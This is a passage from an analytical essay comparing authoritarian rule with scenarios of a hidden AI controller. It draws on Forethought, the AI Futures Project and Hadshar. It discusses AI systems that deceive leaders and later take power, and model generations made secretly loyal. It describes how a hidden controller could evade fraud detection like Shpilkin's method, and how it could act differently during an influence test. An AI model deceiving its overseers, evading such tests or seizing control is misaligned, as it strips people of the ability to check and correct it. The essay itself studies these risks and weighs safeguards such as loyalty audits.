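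Loyal machines would also make force cheaper, because they would not need extra pay to confront a crowd. Gehlbach and colleagues mention a "punisher's dilemma", in which a ruler facing a serious threat has to pay his security forces so much that his threats of repression stop being believable.

Cheap force changes how much a ruler needs to know. In the model of the dictator's dilemma by Gehlbach and colleagues, a ruler who sees a cheering crowd has to decide whether to call out the security forces anyway. He puts the chance that he is really popular at

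*b* / [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*],

where *b* is what he believed beforehand and *q* is the chance that people would cheer even if they disliked him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 50% and *q* is 60%. He is then 62.5% sure of his popularity. If the opposition will challenge him unless it is at least 75% sure, he should call out the forces whenever they cost less than 37.5% of what power is worth to him.

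If using human police would cost a ruler 50%, he risks relying on the public's cheers instead and loses power in three cases out of eight. If using robots would cost him 5%, he deploys them every time and stays in power without ever learning whether anyone likes him. In the model, only very repressive regimes can use force at such a low cost, but loyal machines could make this possible for any regime that bought them.

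A ruler with AI ministers might also not have to choose between able subordinates and loyal ones. An able AI minister would be safe if its loyalty were fixed, but very dangerous if its loyalty only appeared to be. Forethought accepts that a leader might seize power with AI systems that were deceiving him, and that these systems might later take power themselves. The leader would then have unknowingly prepared the way for an AI controller.

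There is very strong evidence that rulers have needed people to stay in power. Bashar al-Assad, for example, fell within two weeks once his soldiers stopped fighting. There is little evidence that machines can replace such people, since studies of AI so far document only savings on some police officers and censors. Forethought says its argument depends on AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can do a soldier's work. It cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour, which mass production might cut to under $1, but such robots cannot yet do every task as well as people can.

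The perfect obedience of AI systems is also an assumption. Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey leaders without question by default, because lawmakers and the public would press for systems that follow the law. It worries that leaders might overcome that pressure. In one of its examples, a government hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict.

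### Successors

Few dictators have solved the problem of succession. Egorov and Sonin (2024) point out in *Authoritarian Institutions* that a successor may have great power over the old ruler's fate, so the ruler will trust few people with the position. Yet a regime with no successor is unstable. The ageing leaders of Egypt, Libya, Zimbabwe and several other countries put off sharing power with an heir for years, and their succession plans failed.

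Egorov and Sonin think a well-organised ruling party can solve the problem, and cite Mexico's PRI and the Chinese Communist Party between 1976 and 2019 as examples. Presidents grow old and ambitious subordinates will not wait indefinitely, so Mexico's presidential elections helped by setting the date of each handover.

Unlike a human ruler, an AI controller would not grow old, so it would not need an election to settle the succession. A human ruler would not need one either if, as Forethought suggests, he could leave AI systems behind to pursue his goals far into the future.

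AI systems do have successors of a kind, though, because developers keep replacing old models with new ones. Forethought describes a company head who tells his AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation then does the same to the one after it. Any replacement could fail to keep the old model's goals. If each had a 99% chance of keeping them, the goals would have about a 61% chance of surviving 50 replacements. At 99.9%, the chance would be about 95%. Nobody knows the true figure, so the claim that AI would end the succession problem is a guess about future engineering. The evidence from human dictators only shows how much a ruler would gain if the guess were right.

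### Known rulers and hidden ones

Mexicans knew that the PRI governed them, so its landslide victories could discourage politicians from leaving the party. A hidden ruler could not use an election this way.

Suppose an AI system secretly chose the candidates of both main parties, and one party won 75% of the vote. A wavering governor would learn that this party was popular or well organised, but nothing about the AI system, because he would not know it had taken part. A hidden ruler also could not use a cult like Hafez al-Assad's, because people cannot act as if they revere someone they have never heard of. Nor would it receive the gratitude for prosperity that many Singaporeans feel towards the People's Action Party.

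In a recession, citizens would blame the ministers and vote them out, while the hidden AI controller stayed in power. Elections have often backfired on autocrats, but an honest election would be safe for a controller that could direct whoever won. It might even make the controller safer, because angry citizens would see the people they blamed leave office.

Hidden rule could also give the controller more reliable information. People would not fear a ruler they do not know about, so they might complain freely about the government, which means a low *q* in the formula above. Gehlbach and colleagues find no dictator's dilemma where repression is minimal, because public support is then probably sincere. The advantage would disappear if the controller had the visible government arrest its critics, since people would then fear the government and hide their opinions.

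The main disadvantage of secret control is the danger of exposure. A known autocrat who loses a by-election or a court case suffers a small defeat. But if a newspaper proved that an AI system had chosen both candidates for president, everyone would learn at once that they had been deceived and that everyone else knew it too. Kuran's model suggests that people who had kept quiet might then suddenly act together. Secrecy therefore matters most to a controller that people could still remove, such as an AI that depended on human workers.

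History is a poor guide to how well hidden rule works, because historians can study only the hidden rulers who were exposed. Most of the well-known powers behind a throne were not hidden.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which the head of an American AI company gains control of the country. He becomes like a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan in the emperor's name, while the president keeps the legal authority. Congress passes a disastrous law and backs down when he urges it to. In one possible ending, Congress and the president last far into the future as harmless, well-liked figures "like the King of England".

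The Japanese knew that the shogun held power, and the British know that their king does not govern. In the scenario, people also come to know about the company head's dominance, first joking about it and later accepting it as a fact. He can then display his strength as the PRI did, and Congress is useful to him for reasons other than concealment, such as making the change of regime look lawful.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a different picture in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. She does not expect the United States to abolish the vote. In her example, small groups within the parties still nominate candidates, but the AI systems they rely on come from large technology companies and are biased towards candidates who approve of what those companies do. Most people have no job and vote for whoever offers the best payments from the state, while a small group of very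 rich people decides foreign policy and investment.

Hadshar compares the America in her example with Russia, where elections also continue without democratic government. But Russians know who rules them, and the Kremlin needs managers and teachers to produce the turnout it wants. In Hadshar's example, nobody has to falsify anything. Her America is closer to the managed democracy Sergei Markov defended, in which wise people correct the voters' choices in advance, combined with something like the PRI's poverty programme. It differs from both because its rulers need nothing from the voters.

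### Looking for a hidden controller

Some tests for electoral fraud depend on the habits of people who invent results, such as favouring certain digits and round percentages. A computer could easily avoid both.

An AI controller could also defeat Shpilkin's method, which detects fraud by checking whether the ruling party's share rises with turnout. Suppose the party wins 140 of 400 votes in one precinct and 280 of 800 in another, or 35% in both. If the controller then moves a tenth of the other parties' votes to the ruling party in every precinct, the results become 166 of 400 and 332 of 800, or 41.5% in both. The party's share still does not rise with turnout, so the method does not detect the fraud.

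This weakness comes from counting votes centrally and without paper, not from AI. If votes were cast on paper, observers could still catch the fraud by counting the ballots themselves at randomly chosen stations.

A hidden AI controller might have no reason to falsify the vote count. It could instead break the first of the seven links in Schedler's chain, the requirement that voters fill the offices that hold power. The votes would be real and the winners would take office, but the controller would make the decisions. Forensic tests of the count, however good, cannot detect this.

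An AI controller would also be difficult to detect by watching officials. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. If a minister follows such advice every time, it may be because the advice is good, because the system is very persuasive, or because she would not get her way if she refused. The system meets the definition of an AI controller only in the last case, and an outsider cannot identify that case until she refuses.

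Researchers could borrow a method from the experiments with election observers. They could pick government departments at random, have them work for a month without the AI system or with one from another supplier, and see whether their decisions changed. A large change would show that the system had a large influence, but proving control would require evidence that it could override a refusal. A controller that knew about the test could also behave differently during it, much as party workers in Ghana moved false registrations to areas without observers.

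### A world with no foreign audience

Foreign governments have given many autocrats a reason to hold elections. *The Strategic Origins of Electoral Authoritarianism* (2017) argues that autocrats weigh these incentives against the costs and risks of controlling the vote, and tests the idea on autocracies without multiparty elections between 1946 and 2010.

Advanced AI could weaken both the reasons to hold elections and the reasons to avoid them. A government that dominated the world would have no foreign donors to please by holding elections, but it would also have less to fear from them if AI made the vote easy and safe to control. The theory therefore does not predict that elections would disappear.

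A bad system under a single world power could also last much longer, because it would have no rivals to bring it down. When Qureshi objected in an interview with Hadshar that earlier totalitarian regimes had all eventually fallen, Hadshar replied that rivals were part of the reason. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that had different systems.

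Her reply is right about Germany but explains less about the other regimes in this comparison. The PRI and Orbán's Fidesz lost elections at home, and in Serbia a crowd in Belgrade gave the final push. A world power could still be defeated in this way if it needed voters, workers or soldiers. The absence of rivals would matter most for a controller that also no longer needed people.

One person gaining control of a country does not by itself remove the foreign audience either. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Chinese diplomats first settle matters with the company head, and then China's leader and the American president endorse the result at a ceremonial meeting. The Chinese know who decides, so the president's part in the ceremony must be meant for someone else, presumably Americans.

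### What the scenarios take for granted

None of these works describes exactly an AI controller behind human institutions. The table sets out what each one does describe.

| Account | Who decides | What has to be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | No single ruler; many AI systems and the institutions that rely on them | AI replaces people in almost all work, including government and policing |
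| Forethought | One person or a small group | AI surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and key institutions use it or a few people monopolise it |
| AI Futures Project | The head of an AI company | Developers can choose an AI's goals but nobody else can reliably check them; one company is far ahead; its head wants power |
| Hadshar, in 80,000 Hours | A small group of very rich people | AI does most or all human work, and the rich have much better access to it |

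The most important assumption is that AI can do nearly all human work, because a ruler would then no longer need other people. Hadshar says she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American national output for over a century. That share has not yet collapsed, so the weakening of citizens they describe is still a prediction.

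The AI Futures Project admits that two of its assumptions are hard to reconcile. If nobody can tell what goals an AI system has, it is hard to see how its developers could be sure they gave it the right ones. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes an unlikely but serious danger that human-level AI will concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. He also thinks that AI might bring abundance and great freedom.

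Kulveit and colleagues come closest to describing an AI controller, because in their account people do lose power to machines, though no machine needs to be in charge. Governments adopt AI because it is efficient and because rival states do, and each step looks reasonable. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control in this sense without any AI system gaining it.

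An authoritarian ruler keeps a façade on purpose and can decide to stop. In a gradual loss of power to AI, the parliament continues because nobody has abolished it, not because anyone chose to keep it as a façade, and its members may sincerely believe that they govern. Theories of why rulers hold elections are of little help here, since there is no ruler whose reasons they could explain.

An AI that ruled alone and needed nobody would have few of an autocrat's reasons for keeping a parliament, but it might have others. Its developers might have trained it to respect legal forms, or it might have kept the parliament to avoid trouble while it was weaker and later had no reason to close it. Miller (2013), in *Electoral authoritarianism and democracy*, models a dictator who uses elections to learn what policies citizens want, because he does not otherwise know how likely they are to revolt. An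 AI that faced no risk of revolt would need this information only if it cared what citizens wanted. Whether it cared would depend on its goals, and the study of dictators provides no evidence about those.

### Why a controller might need a coalition after all

The second case, in which an AI still depends on people, looks much more like ordinary authoritarian rule. The controller would need chip engineers, electricians and miners, as a dictator needs colonels and governors. Its coalition might be smaller, but each member could be harder to replace. Losing 100 deserters barely weakens an army of 100,000, but losing 100 of the only 200 people who know how to run a chip factory could shut it down.

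Such people could demand a great deal, and the controller would have trouble convincing them that it would keep its promises. Egorov and Sonin argue that autocrats have particular difficulty making believable promises because so little constrains them. The problem would be worse if the workers expected machines to replace them. Suppose an AI controller offers its engineers lifelong comfort in return for five years' work on the robots that will do their jobs. After five years it will no longer need them, so they have good reason to doubt the offer and to use their power while they have it.

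A parliament could not guarantee the bargain. In Boix and Svolik's theory, a council restrains a ruler only while its members can credibly threaten to rebel, and the engineers would be helping to build the machines that took away their ability to make that threat. According to Qureshi, Hadshar raises the possibility that AI systems could enforce agreements permanently, though she adds that nobody knows whether this will be technically possible. If it is, the controller could bind itself without a council.

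Even a controller that needed no people might need to manage other AI systems. It would probably consist of many copies doing different jobs. In the framework of Chin and colleagues, whoever is in control needs each part of a system to have goals that fit the overall goal, and parts whose work overlaps to have goals that fit each other's. Copies that started out identical could still conflict. One that ran the electricity grid and one that ran the army would have different information, and might disagree about whether a city or a weapons factory should lose power in a shortage.

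Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI systems to coordinate much more easily than people do. Identical copies have no families to enrich and may have no careers to protect, which removes some common causes of human quarrels. Neither view has been tested on anything like a government. Disputes among the copies would be a reason to expect some kind of council to settle them. That council would not have to include humans, so the disputes would not be a reason to expect a human parliament to matter again.

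### Institutions that turn on their controller

Institutions keep their formal powers even when nobody uses them. This has been dangerous for human rulers, as Egypt's government found with its constitutional court.

The Tokugawa family governed Japan from 1603, while the emperor in Kyoto held a higher formal rank but had little power. In 1868 the family's enemies proclaimed the restoration of imperial rule and won the civil war that followed. Generations of shoguns had seen no need to abolish the emperor's title, and it let the rebels claim to be the lawful side.

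In Mexico, Plutarco Elías Calles, who brought together the party that became the PRI, dominated three presidents after he left office in 1928. He then backed Lázaro Cárdenas for the presidency. Cárdenas used the office's legal powers to remove Calles's allies from the cabinet and the army, and in 1936 he exiled Calles.

An AI controller that kept a president and a congress would run a similar risk. A president who discovered the truth could order the army to shut down the data centres, and the soldiers would know the order was lawful. This would matter only if there were still human soldiers, or machines that followed the law. The Japanese rebels had armies of their own, and Cárdenas had the support of generals and organised workers. Legal authority helped them use that strength but could not have replaced it.

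For this reason, who has access to advanced AI may matter more than which institutions survive. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough of it to carry out a coup. Hadshar would like several branches of government to have the best systems. She also sees some hope in the fact that very many people now have a little leverage each. AI tools could help them act together. A court or a congress with capable systems of its own could check what it was told and would be harder to reduce to a façade.

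Some safeguards against one possible ruler would help another. Qureshi reports Hadshar's example of auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. Such audits could stop a company from planning a coup, but they could also stop a well-meaning company from keeping a hidden way to disable its systems if the government tried to use them to seize power.
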